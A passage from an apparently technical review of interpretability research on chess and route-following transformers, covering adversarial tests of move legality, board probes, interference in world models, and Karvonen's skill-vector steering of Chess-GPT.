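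General-purpose language models, by contrast, do better with the notation that contains more hints. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), they made fewer illegal moves with PGN-style notation than with UCI. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two such models learned chess from further training with PGN-style moves but did much worse with UCI. Both papers suggest that the models had seen more chess in the PGN style, so the results are weak evidence about the check sign's effect. To isolate that effect, someone would have to train two identical networks from scratch on the same PGN games, with every "+" removed from one network's data.

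## Adversarial games: evidence that the decoded board is not used

In a board edit, researchers change the decoded position and check whether the network's moves change to match. Balogh and Jelasity left the activations alone and looked for legal games in which a chess network replies with an illegal move. They found such games for all of their networks, and concluded that in most of them the board a probe decodes has no causal role in predicting moves. If they are right, the edits may show only that an experimenter can force a board on the network, not that the network normally uses one.

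### Soundness and how to disprove it

A network is sound if it never predicts an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after the sequence s, and m(s) the move the network picks. Soundness requires

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s after which at least one legal move exists.

A single illegal move disproves soundness, so a network whose moves are 99.98% legal is not sound. The definition doesn't require the network to consider every legal move. That requirement would be too strict because, in general, no learner can recover a set of rules exactly from sample sequences alone, whereas soundness is possible in theory.

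Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six game collections and four training objectives. Three collections contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others are 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by Stockfish, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used. One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. Another trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal tokens, so that a bad legal move counts as much as a good one. The remaining two combine each of these with a linear board probe trained along with the network. On unseen games, the networks trained on the 10 million random games, the Stockfish games or the Lichess games made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

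In the tests, an adversary plays White and the network plays Black, always choosing its most probable token. Each game starts with ten moves from a training game. The adversary may make only legal moves, and it wins if the network's reply breaks the rules. The strongest adversary looks one reply ahead. After the game so far, s, it plays

the legal move a that maximises the largest M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b,

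where M is the probability the network gives to a reply. If the network's likeliest illegal reply to one move has a probability of 2%, and to another 30%, the adversary plays the second. The other opponents choose White's moves in simpler ways. These are their success rates over 1,000 games against two networks trained by next-token prediction:

| How White chooses a legal move | 10 million random games | Lichess | Lichess, after 20 random moves | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
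|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | about 39% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Makes the probe's board least accurate | 54.1% | about 6% | 8.0% | 24.5% |
| Plays the move the network finds least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 16.5% | 37.4% |
| Plays at random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| Plays the move the network finds most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% | 20.3% | 35.1% |

Even the strongest adversary's games against the network trained on 10 million random games lasted an average of 51.5 moves after the opening, counting both sides, so the network made about 26 replies per game.

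The Lichess network at first seemed much closer to being sound. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this was because it predicts good moves and so tends to stay in familiar positions. When they replaced the openings with random legal moves, the strongest adversary's success rate rose from about 39% to 86.4%. They conclude that the network has not learned the abstract rules of chess.

They draw a similar conclusion from games longer than 150 moves, the limit in training, where many networks suddenly became unreliable. They argue that a network with an abstract board should not depend on the length of the game. But a GPT-2 network learns a separate vector for each place in the text, and the vectors for places beyond the training length are never trained, so the network could fail there even if it had represented the board well until then. LLaMA networks, which handle places in the text differently,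 sometimes played legal moves beyond the limit.

### Attacking the probe

Soundness concerns only the moves, so to connect the failures to the decoded board, Balogh and Jelasity used the adversary that makes the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. If the network used that board to choose its moves, a badly misread board should lead to illegal moves. The probe did become less accurate, yet this adversary won less often than random play against all twelve networks trained on random games. Against the Lichess network, it did worse even than an opponent playing the moves the network itself ranked highest.

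These totals count both illegal moves and games in which the network predicts the end of a game that isn't over. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually just after a player blunders, so a network trained on them is likely to learn to predict early endings. Against the opponent that plays the moves the network rates most probable, the Lichess network wrongly predicted the end in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0%. That opponent's high success rate therefore has little to do with whether the network can play legally.

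If only illegal moves count, the attack on the probe looks stronger. These are the shares of games in which it forced one from the next-token networks trained on random games:

| Training games | Attack on the probe | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 70.0% | 60.9% |
| 2 million | 38.5% | 29.8% |
| 10 million | 13.4% | 9.3% |

Across all four objectives, the attack forced more illegal moves than random play in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games, though in one the difference was negligible. The attack therefore appears weak largely because of failures other than illegal moves.

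The result does not prove that these networks use the board, because strange positions could harm the probe and the moves separately. An opponent that chose the moves to which the network assigned the lowest probability, without using the probe, caused even more illegal moves (25.6% for the network trained on 10 million games). The attack on the probe is also crude because it adds up the errors on all 64 squares, so a misread rook in a distant corner counts as much as a misread piece that determines which replies are legal.

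### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The gradient of an error is the direction in which a small change to the activations increases that error fastest. Balogh and Jelasity calculated the gradients of the probe's error on the board and the network's error on the next token, both at the last layer. They expected these gradients to point in similar directions if the two tasks shared a representation. The average cosine between the two gradients was at most 0.034 in each of the 24 networks, so Balogh and Jelasity infer that the tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

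But random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about ±0.036, so this result can't show that the network keeps the two tasks apart.

The averages do show a small but real overlap. With random directions, positive and negative cosines would cancel out, and an average over 10,000 games would almost always be within 0.001 of zero. The next-token Lichess network's average is 0.034. A tiny step that corrects the board therefore reduces next-token error by about 3.4% as much as an equally long step in the best direction for reducing it.

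A network that does choose its moves from a board could produce gradients like these, because gradients reflect the remaining errors, not the information the network used. Suppose the network correctly represents a white pawn on c2 and, partly for that reason, gives c2 a 60% probability of being the next start square. If the player moves that pawn, following the move gradient would raise the 60%. Following the board gradient would correct whatever the probe misread, perhaps a black knight on the far side of the board. The pawn contributed to the move prediction but barely affects the board gradient, because the probe already reads it correctly.

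The measure is even less informative for the most accurate probes. Three networks had an average cosine of zero to three decimal places, and in all three the jointly trained probe classified almost 100% of squares correctly. When a probe has almost no error, its gradient is close to zero, so the gradient's direction means little.

Another problem is that all of Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, after which the network only converts its activations into scores for the tokens. Karvonen found that editing the board at Chess-GPT's last layer alone has almost no effect, although edits in the middle layers work well. So even if the last-layer board has no influence on the moves, the board could still have influenced them several layers earlier. A more direct test would compare the gradient of a particular move's probability at a middle layer with the direction for the piece that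 makes the move.

### A correct board with an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity also examined the illegal moves that the attack on the probe produced. If errors in the decoded board had caused these moves, they should be legal on that board. Only 19.3% of the illegal moves from the next-token Lichess network were legal on the decoded board, as were only 2.3% of those from the version trained jointly with a probe.

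It is hard to tell whether 19.3% is low without a baseline. This network's probe misreads about two squares per board in ordinary games. Two mistakes would seldom make an arbitrary illegal move legal, so 19.3% could be well above chance. That would suggest the probe and the network's moves share some errors. One could test this by checking how often the same illegal moves are legal on boards with as many errors on unrelated squares.

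The remaining four-fifths could mean that the network ignores the board, or that it uses the board badly. A person can know where every piece stands and still move the king onto a square that a distant bishop attacks. The types of error give some support to the second explanation. Moving from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece would clearly indicate a wrong board, but two other kinds of mistake were always among the most common. One was choosing a piece that couldn't move, for instance because another piece blocked it or because it couldn't answer a check. The other was breaking more complicated rules, such as those for castling and for keeping the two kings apart. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a wrong board can cause these errors too, so the error types alone can't show which explanation is right.

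Training the network and the probe together gives better evidence that something other than the board limits legal play. In the Lichess network, joint training raised the probe's accuracy on occupied squares from 91.8% to 99.99%. Yet the share of legal moves in ordinary games barely changed, from 99.85% to 99.83%, and the strongest adversary's win rate fell only from 39% to about 35%. If the main difficulty were knowing where the pieces are, a nearly perfect board should have helped more. However, the network may have completed this board only in its last layers, too late to use it.

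Joint training did help when games opened with 60 random moves. An opponent playing random moves beat the jointly trained network in 34.3% of these games, compared with 49.5% for the network trained without it. The strongest adversary's success rate fell from 86.4% to 79.7%. The 15-point drop against random play is too large to be due to the choice of games, but it comes from comparing only two trained networks. Balogh and Jelasity call the benefit of joint training negligible, but these figures suggest that it matters more when the network can rely less on patterns learned from human games.

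None of Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, including those in the appendices, changed the activations directly. Davis and colleagues did so in a network with the same number of layers and the same width, also trained on Lichess games in UCI, and most of their deletions worked. Both sets of results make sense if such a network uses the board in its middle layers and has an unused copy at the end. Anyone can test this on the original networks, because Balogh and Jelasity have published all of them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their collection, *chess-models*, contains 48 networks (half of them LLaMA models) and 24 board probes. The test would need new probes for the middle layers. If the network uses the board in those layers, strengthening the correct board there should make the illegal move less likely in a game that the adversary is about to win.

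### Accurate moves from an incoherent map

Balogh and Jelasity extend a critique of next-move accuracy from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). That paper illustrates the problem with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns. Each column holds 1,000 discs, and the only rule is that players can't use a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one-seventh contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because for most of the game no column is full.

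In this game, two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test has to cover more than the next move. Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests. The compression test takes two move sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. Both tests count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1%. An advantage of Balogh and Jelasity's adversaries is that they don't depend on such a threshold.

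Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The network trained on random routes predicted a legal turn almost every time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy. The network scored almost perfectly on the distinction test but only 0.50 on the compression test. A map reconstructed from its routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When detours replaced the network's choice 75% of the time with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid.

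The network's mistakes are not just random noise on top of a correct map. Vafa and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and reconstructing a map from those routes. That map was much closer to the real street map than the one reconstructed from the network's routes.

The compression test is strict, however, because every step in all 30 sampled continuations must pass the threshold. If each continuation has 80 moves, a pair of routes must pass 2,400 checks. If errors are independent, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 per check would make about half the pairs fail. A low score may therefore reflect rare errors over long continuations rather than confusion about where the two routes led.

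### Interference between faithful representations

The strongest reply to this critique is *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which examines the same taxi network under the name TaxiGPT. They found a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits to it and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

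They then edited the taxi's position. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different compass directions. At layer 11 only, they subtracted the activation direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the activation direction for the other intersection. The edit succeeded if the network's next move would reach the destination from the new location. This happened in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with none without an edit and 8.0% with the activation directions of random intersections. Random intersections are a better control than the random vectors in the chess experiments, because the network also uses their activation directions.

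Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's illegal turns to the way it stores the map. It packs directions for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of the activation space, so they overlap, which is known as superposition. In ordinary routes, the signal for the current intersection is strong enough to dominate, but it weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Noise in the position directions also grows with the number of moves, and another intersection's direction can then favour a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real location. States this late in a route and this far from the destination were only 0.1% of those in ordinary routes and 5.4% of those in the routes the researchers generated to test the network, but they accounted for 57.4% of its failures.

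This would explain why adding random errors did not reproduce the strange map. When the network confuses two intersections, the illegal turn it makes often belongs to a real street somewhere else. Most confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the correct intersection was still the most active, but weaker signals from other intersections made the illegal turn likely. Clearing this noise from the position directions cut the probability of illegal turns in these cases by 90%, so the network was using its representation of position. A probe would still have read the right intersection while the network made an illegal turn, just as in Balogh and Jelasity's chess games. A correct board followed by an illegal move therefore does not by itself show that a chess model does not use its board.

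Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the direction for the correct intersection after every move:

| Test | Normal | Correct position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Routes completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The gains show that later layers use the position, but they are far from complete, especially with detours. Interference may not be the only cause of failure, or a single edit may be too crude to remove it. In the compression test, the network's activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes for all 146 pairs checked, including the 94 that failed. Moving the destination further away without changing the routes lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. The failures therefore arose later, during the long continuations.

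The reply does not apply to every network that Vafa and colleagues trained. In the two trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy. Both networks failed on almost every route with detours, so the original conclusion still holds for them. Networks seem to learn less about the map from purposeful routes than from random ones, much as Othello networks trained on human games gave poor results.

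The training objective can also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. On the Manhattan routes, this produced a map closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, and a probe predicted the next intersection from the current state and a given turn in 94.8% of cases with this objective and 81.9% without it.

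No one has yet shown that interference causes illegal moves in chess networks. Interference is a plausible cause, since deleting one pawn from Chess-GPT's board also blurred the other pawns. But a taxi is at only one intersection at a time, while a chess network has to represent up to 32 pieces at once and work out how they block and attack one another. Errors in that calculation could produce illegal moves even when the network represents every piece clearly.

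### How well networks can track a board

Illegal moves after unfamiliar openings could also mean that the network has lost track of the position. Chess-World-Model, Walker and Lyons's benchmark of 10 million Lichess games, tests tracking separately, because its networks output positions and never have to choose a move. Besides a transformer, Walker and Lyons tested three recurrent designs, which carry a hidden state forward and update it with each move. These are the results for the largest networks, with about 35 to 43 million parameters:

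| Network | Positions correct, human games | Entire games correct, human | Positions correct, random games | Entire games correct, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 99.61% | 72.93% | 4.87% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 98.97% | 73.46% | 4.36% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.76% | 81.13% | 10.83% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 99.60% | 61.19% | 5.71% |

Recurrent networks did better at smaller sizes. With two layers, they got between 96.6% and 99.1% of positions in human games right, compared with 74.4% for the transformer. With six layers, the difference almost disappeared, so a transformer can learn to track human games nearly perfectly if it is trained on the positions themselves.

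All 1,968 distinct moves in the random test games also occur in the training games, so the networks fail on random games because of the positions and the length of the games. Length also changes the networks' ranking. Gated DeltaNet was second best on random games cut to human length, with 98.7% of positions correct, but worst on full-length ones.

Balogh and Jelasity's next-token networks had the harder task of inferring the board from moves alone. After 60 random moves followed by adversarial play, some of their illegal replies probably occurred because the network represented the board incorrectly, rather than because it failed to use a correct board. The test of whether illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board covered only games with familiar openings. Repeating it after random openings, with a probe at a middle layer, would help show how many of the additional failures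 come from errors in the represented board.

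## Adding and subtracting a skill vector in Chess-GPT

Besides editing the board, Karvonen tried to edit Chess-GPT's estimate of the players' skill, and found that adding one vector to the activations makes the network win more games. The gain is small in ordinary games and large in games that begin with random moves.

### Why predicting moves involves estimating strength

Suppose White can capture a pawn, but the pawn is a trap. Among weak players, 60% take it and the rest retreat. Among strong players, only 10% take it. A network that sees both groups equally often and can't tell them apart does best by giving the capture a probability of 35%, for an average penalty of 0.65 per move (−log p, with natural logarithms). A network that can tell them apart would give it 60% for weak players and 10% for strong ones, which lowers the average penalty to 0.50. Training therefore rewards the network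 for internally estimating the player's skill.

As with the Othello networks trained on two rule sets, the best prediction is an average of the predictions for each case, weighted by the probability of that case. A network that assigns a 90% probability to White being weak should give the capture a 55% probability, and one that assigns a 90% probability to White being strong should give it 15%. The first network could compute what a strong player would do and still predict the mistake.

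### Reading strength from the activations

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, since a few opening moves are weak evidence of a player's skill. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network. These figures are hard to interpret because most players were rated between 1550 and 1900. A probe that always output 1725 would be within 175 points for everyone in that range.

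He then tested the probe on an easier task, separating players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It classified 90.5% correctly on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer one. On untrained networks, the figures were 69.3% and 70.2%, well above the 50% expected from guessing if the groups were equal in size. Karvonen found it odd that probes on untrained networks do better at deeper layers. This is possibly because each attention layer mixes in more of the earlier text, even with random weights, so a probe could detect crude signs such as the number of captures.

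In the trained networks, the skill probe is most accurate at the last layer, while the board probe is most accurate at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill while it works out the board and some candidate moves, and that in the final layers this estimate influences which of those moves it chooses.

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen warned that the network may have learned some feature that is mostly correlated with skill, in which case the probe is not measuring skill itself. For example, weak players have often given pieces away by turn 25, so a lopsided board is evidence of weak play. Baldwin's Othello experiment shows how informative such cues can be, since his probe identified a player type with 93% accuracy on a network that had never been trained on games by such players.

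### Two skill vectors

The skill probe has two columns of 512 numbers, w_low and w_high. With only two classes, its answer depends on the difference between their scores:

P(high) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x · d)), where d = w_high − w_low.

Karvonen's skill vector d is derived from a probe. Adding α · d/‖d‖ to the activations x raises x · d by the same amount, α‖d‖, in every game. Karvonen also tried only adding the probe's high-skill column or only subtracting its low-skill column. Each helped, but doing both worked best.

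The other vector comes from contrastive activations. At each layer, Karvonen subtracted the average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average activation in 2,000 games by strong players, again using turns 25 to 35.

His published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, computes this vector by adding up the activations from all of White's counted turns in each game, then dividing by the number of games instead of the number of turns. There are about ten counted turns per game, so a scale of 0.1 adds roughly the whole average difference between strong and weak players, not a tenth of it. The residual stream also keeps what each layer adds, so editing several layers in a row can push the activations several times that far.

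These are the settings that gave Karvonen's best results, with layers apparently numbered from 0:

| Edit | Contrastive vector: layers | Scale | Probe vector: layers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, add skill | 11–15 | 0.1 | 13–15 | 2.5 |
| 8 layers, add skill | 4–7 | 0.1 | 5–7 | 0.6 |
| 16 layers, subtract skill | 1–15 | −0.1 | 7–15 | −1.1 |
| 8 layers, subtract skill | 3–7 | −0.2 | 5–7 | −1.2 |

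The two sets of scales aren't comparable, because he set the probe vectors to length 1 and didn't rescale the contrastive ones. In both cases he added the vector at every character of the game, by changing a constant that the layer already adds to its output. The edit worked at all stages of the game, although the vectors came from turns 25 to 35.

Karvonen reports that the contrastive vector was more successful in every test. When used to raise skill after random openings, it gave win rates of 43.2% and 31.3% for the larger and smaller networks, compared with 42.2% and 24.7% for the probe vector. The difference for the larger network is too small to mean much. But the probe vector was better at lowering skill. Subtracting it cut the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, compared with 11.9% and 5.5% for the contrastive vector. Karvonen may have judged success partly by something else, such as how many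 moves stayed legal.

### Results against Stockfish

Each network played 5,000 games in each setting against Stockfish at level 0, its weakest. Stockfish could examine up to 100,000 positions per move, a different limit from the one in Karvonen's earlier benchmark, where the 16-layer network scored 64%. Half the settings used the standard starting position, and half began with 20 random moves. The win rates count a draw as half a win. The numbers in brackets are the rating differences from Stockfish, calculated from the win rates with the Elo formula.

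| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% (+144) | 72.3% (+167) | 11.9% (−348) |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% (−279) | 43.2% (−48) | 5.9% (−481) |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% (−3) | 54.8% (+33) | 5.5% (−494) |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% (−292) | 31.3% (−137) | 3.6% (−571) |

The 16-layer network lost about 420 points when games started with random openings, and adding the skill vector restored about 230 of them, or 55%. Each figure has a random error of less than 20 points.

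The vector multiplied the win rate by 2.6 in the 16-layer network and doubled it in the 8-layer one. Karvonen suggests that the larger network may have more hidden ability for the vector to bring out, but its larger gain may instead reflect a larger loss. The smaller network lost only about 290 points to random openings and regained about 155 (54%), nearly the same share as the larger network regained.

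From the standard starting position, adding the vector gained the 16-layer network only 2.7 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce such a difference between two settings chosen in advance, but Karvonen reports the best results he found. If he had compared ten equally good settings over 5,000 games each, the best would have beaten their average by about one point through luck. Luck of that size could explain part of the 2.7-point gain but hardly any of the 26.5-point gain after random openings. He also lists only one best setting per network for adding skill. If he chose it using games with random openings, another setting might do better from the standard position.

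Subtracting the vector lowered both networks' performance by about 490 points in games from the standard starting position. This is weaker evidence than the gains, because many kinds of damage would make a network lose. Karvonen kept only settings in which more than 98% of moves were legal, which rules out severe damage, but a network can play much worse while still making legal moves. He did not test whether the weakened networks made the same mistakes as weak human players.

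### Random moves as evidence of weak players

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that the collapse after random openings occurs because the network predicts how a game will continue. Strong players don't begin a game with 20 random moves, so the network should predict more weak play after such an opening, even if it could find better moves.

If each of ten random moves by White is twice as likely to come from a weak player as from a strong one, together they multiply the odds that White is weak by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. When Karvonen ran his skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low skill.

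This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it very hard. Karvonen trained the probe on human games, and its only two outputs are "strong" and "weak". These games would therefore get one of those labels even if the network treated them as unlike any human game.

The pattern of win rates is better evidence. The vector should help most where the network's estimate of the player's skill is too low, and adding it gained 232 points after random openings compared with 23 from the standard start. Karvonen attributes the small gain in ordinary games to the training data, in which the average rating is 1690. He thinks this is higher than the network's playing strength, so predicting a stronger player would add little. When the vector was subtracted, the 16-layer network also lost fewer points after random openings than from the standard start, about 200 compared with 490, which is expected if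 it was already predicting weak play.

Training on stronger players should make the collapse smaller, and a follow-up project provides a rough test. *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* describes a 50-million-parameter transformer trained on Lichess games that White always won, with White rated at least 1300. Later stages of training used stronger players. Twenty random moves cut this network's score from 71.2% to 42.4%, a loss of about 210 Elo points, half of Chess-GPT's. A Mamba network, which has a different design, lost about 220 points.

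The project's author credits the cleaner data and the use of Lichess games instead of games between chess programs. The choice of Lichess can't explain the difference from this Chess-GPT, which also learned from Lichess games. The follow-up differed in other ways too, including a larger collection of games and an opponent slightly weaker than Stockfish's lowest level. The comparison therefore supports Karvonen's explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of player strength.

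The edit did not recover about 190 of the lost points. Karvonen leaves open whether the network struggles with such unfamiliar games or whether a better edit would recover more. A fixed scale may also be too small for some games, because it moves the probe's score by the same amount however low the score started. One could calculate the scale separately for each game, as Karvonen tried for deleted pieces.

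### Unbalanced positions

A commenter on LessWrong raised the simpler possibility that twenty random moves leave one side with a large advantage, so that luck decides the game and every player's results move towards 50%. Karvonen responded by playing versions of Stockfish against each other, with 5,000 games per setting. The stronger version always played White.

| Random moves | Level 2 against level 0 | Level 15 against level 9 |
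|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 77.9% | 67.5% |

The margin of error is about one percentage point. Twenty random moves didn't reduce the stronger program's score in either match. Karvonen thought the rise to 72.8% might come from White's advantage in moving first from an unusual position.

Chess-GPT evidently handles positions from random openings much worse than Stockfish does, since its win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Luck also can't explain a win rate that low, because games decided by chance would have moved it towards 50%.

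### A general disturbance

Random openings could also disrupt Chess-GPT's computation in ways unrelated to any estimate of skill. Balogh and Jelasity found that their Lichess network made more illegal moves after random openings, and Walker and Lyons's networks tracked the board less accurately in random games. Similar disruption probably caused some of Chess-GPT's lost points.

This explains the gain as well only if the skill vector repairs the disruption, which could happen if random moves push the activations outside their usual range and the vector happens to push them back. Karvonen built the vector from ordinary games by strong and weak players, so there is no obvious reason for it to point from random games towards normal ones. Still, the two directions may overlap, since random games and weak players' games both contain many pointless moves and lost pieces.

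An experimenter could measure the overlap by comparing the skill vector with a "normality" vector, the average activation in ordinary games minus the average in random-opening games. The evidence for a repair would be strong if the normality vector restored as much strength as the skill vector, and if the skill vector stopped working once its overlap with the normality vector was removed. The ordinary games would need to come from players of similar strength, so that the normality vector doesn't also measure skill.

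The follow-up project tried a related edit on its Mamba network, using the difference between the activations in games it won and games it lost. The results were mixed, with slight improvements in some settings. A network can win without playing well if its opponent blunders. This network had also learned only from games that White won, so it may have had little tendency to predict weak play even before the edit.

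### Lower temperature and "transcendence"

The vector might also work by making the network's choices less random. A model samples moves at some temperature τ, which changes each probability pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/τ) / (the sum of pⱼ^(1/τ) over all the options j).

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most probable option. Suppose the best move has a probability of 40% and twelve mistakes have 5% each. At τ = 0.5, the best move's probability rises to 84%. A vector that sharpened the probabilities this way would improve play without changing any estimate of skill.

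This effect can be large. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers much like Chess-GPT, with 50 million parameters and the same number of characters. They limited each training set to games by players below a maximum rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a network plays better than everyone whose games it learned from.

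The proposed explanation is that the network acts like a majority vote. Weak players often find the best move, but they make different mistakes. A network that imitates all of them gives each mistake a small probability, and a low temperature removes it. Much of the benefit comes from a few positions. In games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that Stockfish ranked best rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

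The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of that training set. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors.

Sharpening would therefore help most when a network is predicting weak players' moves, which is the pattern Karvonen found. If random openings make Chess-GPT predict weak play, sharpening could recover many points by acting as a vote among weak players' moves. The contrast between 232 and 23 points doesn't rule this out.

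The temperature of the games matters more, but Karvonen's paper doesn't state it for the matches against Stockfish. The follow-up project's playing program, which adapts his, starts each move at a temperature of 0.001 and raises it only after an illegal attempt. If his games used a similar setting, the unedited network was already choosing the most probable character nearly every time. In that case, sharpening the probabilities further would leave those choices unchanged, so the vector must have changed which characters ranked highest. Replaying the matches at a known temperature near 0 would test this.

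Raising the network's estimate of a player's skill has a different effect from lowering the temperature when many weak players make the same mistake. In the earlier example, a network that assigns a 90% probability to White being weak falls into the trap 55% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 60%, and near 0 the network always falls into the trap. Raising the estimate of skill lowers the probability to 15%.

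Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction for models in general in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call the majority vote "skill denoising" and contrast it with "skill selection", in which a model relies on the people who know most about the case. They also describe "skill generalization", in which a model combines knowledge that no single person has.

Researchers tested denoising by training language models on invented facts from simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model that always chose its most probable answer got more than 80% right. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'. Choosing the most probable answer works like a vote, so it fails when the experts share misconceptions, but selection can still help if the people who write about a topic are more likely to know it.

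Zhang and colleagues proved that if each teacher is equally likely to have produced any given input, an ideal imitator can't beat its best teacher without a lower temperature. Chess games don't meet that condition, because the moves so far reveal something about the players. Karvonen's explanation is that the random opening makes the network wrongly rely on weak players, and adding the vector makes it rely on stronger ones.

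Evidence from another chess transformer shows that a skill setting can do more than sharpen. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which receives a player's rating as an input. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

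depth = (the sum of layer × size of change) / (the sum of the sizes of change).

For forks that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings, depending on the piece. Litman also checked whether this only reflected greater confidence in good moves. As the rating rose, the probability of the best alternative to the fork fell from 13–15% to 6–9%, but that move's depth still increased by 0.22 to 0.29 layers.

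A pure change of temperature multiplies every move's score by the same number. This would scale every head's effect equally and leave the average depth unchanged, so Maia-3's rating input must do something else. Chess-GPT, unlike Maia-3, was trained without ratings, so this result doesn't directly apply to it. Repeating the measurement on Chess-GPT with and without the skill vector would show whether the vector also changes which parts of the network matter.

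### Style and the missing placebo

Strong and weak players differ in the openings they choose, when they exchange pieces and the positions they reach by turn 25, as well as in the quality of their moves. Averaging over 2,000 games removes the habits of individual players but keeps any habit that correlates with strength. Karvonen's vector may therefore combine skill with a style, or with a type of position that strong players tend to reach. Both of his vectors come from the same kind of comparison, so their similar effects don't rule this out.

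A different kind of chess model suggests that skill and style can be at least partly separated. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) represents each player by a learned vector. For 100 pairs of players, the researchers moved gradually from the weak player's vector u_w to the strong player's vector u_s:

(1 − λ)u_w + λu_s, with λ rising from 0 to 1.

The resulting models' playing strength rose from one player's level toward the other's. The researchers also built vectors for particular habits, such as making good use of a pair of bishops, and added them to 2,000 other players' vectors. This strengthened the chosen habit and modestly affected other attributes. So an edit can target style without changing everything else, but moving from one player to another changes both skill and style. Karvonen's vector may also change both.

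A direction for "keep the position simple" might improve Chess-GPT's results against Stockfish without representing anyone's rating. One could argue that a style that wins more games is part of skill, but the distinction between style and skill still matters when asking whether the network uses an estimate of the players' strength.

Karvonen did not report a placebo edit along another meaningful direction, one of the two controls that revealed caveats in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*. Even a random control is useful for edits meant to improve play. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), strengthening selected features of the chess network Maia-2 raised its rate of best moves at the lowest skill setting from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

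A good placebo for Chess-GPT's skill vector would be the difference in average activations between two groups of games with the same ratings but different styles, such as games with early and late queen exchanges. The experimenter would add this placebo at the same layers and strength as the skill vector. If it restored a similar number of points after random openings, the skill vector's gain would not be specific to skill.

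### An experiment to separate the explanations

Win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because any edit that improves play raises win rates. Predictions of human moves would be more informative. An experimenter could take Lichess games that Chess-GPT has not seen, add the skill vector, and measure the average penalty on the moves that weak and strong players made. It would also help to collect positions where most weak players choose the same bad move and most strong players avoid it.

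The explanations predict different effects from adding the vector:

| If the vector... | Predictions of human moves | Probability of a mistake most weak players make |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the estimate of skill | Better for strong players, worse for weak ones | Falls |
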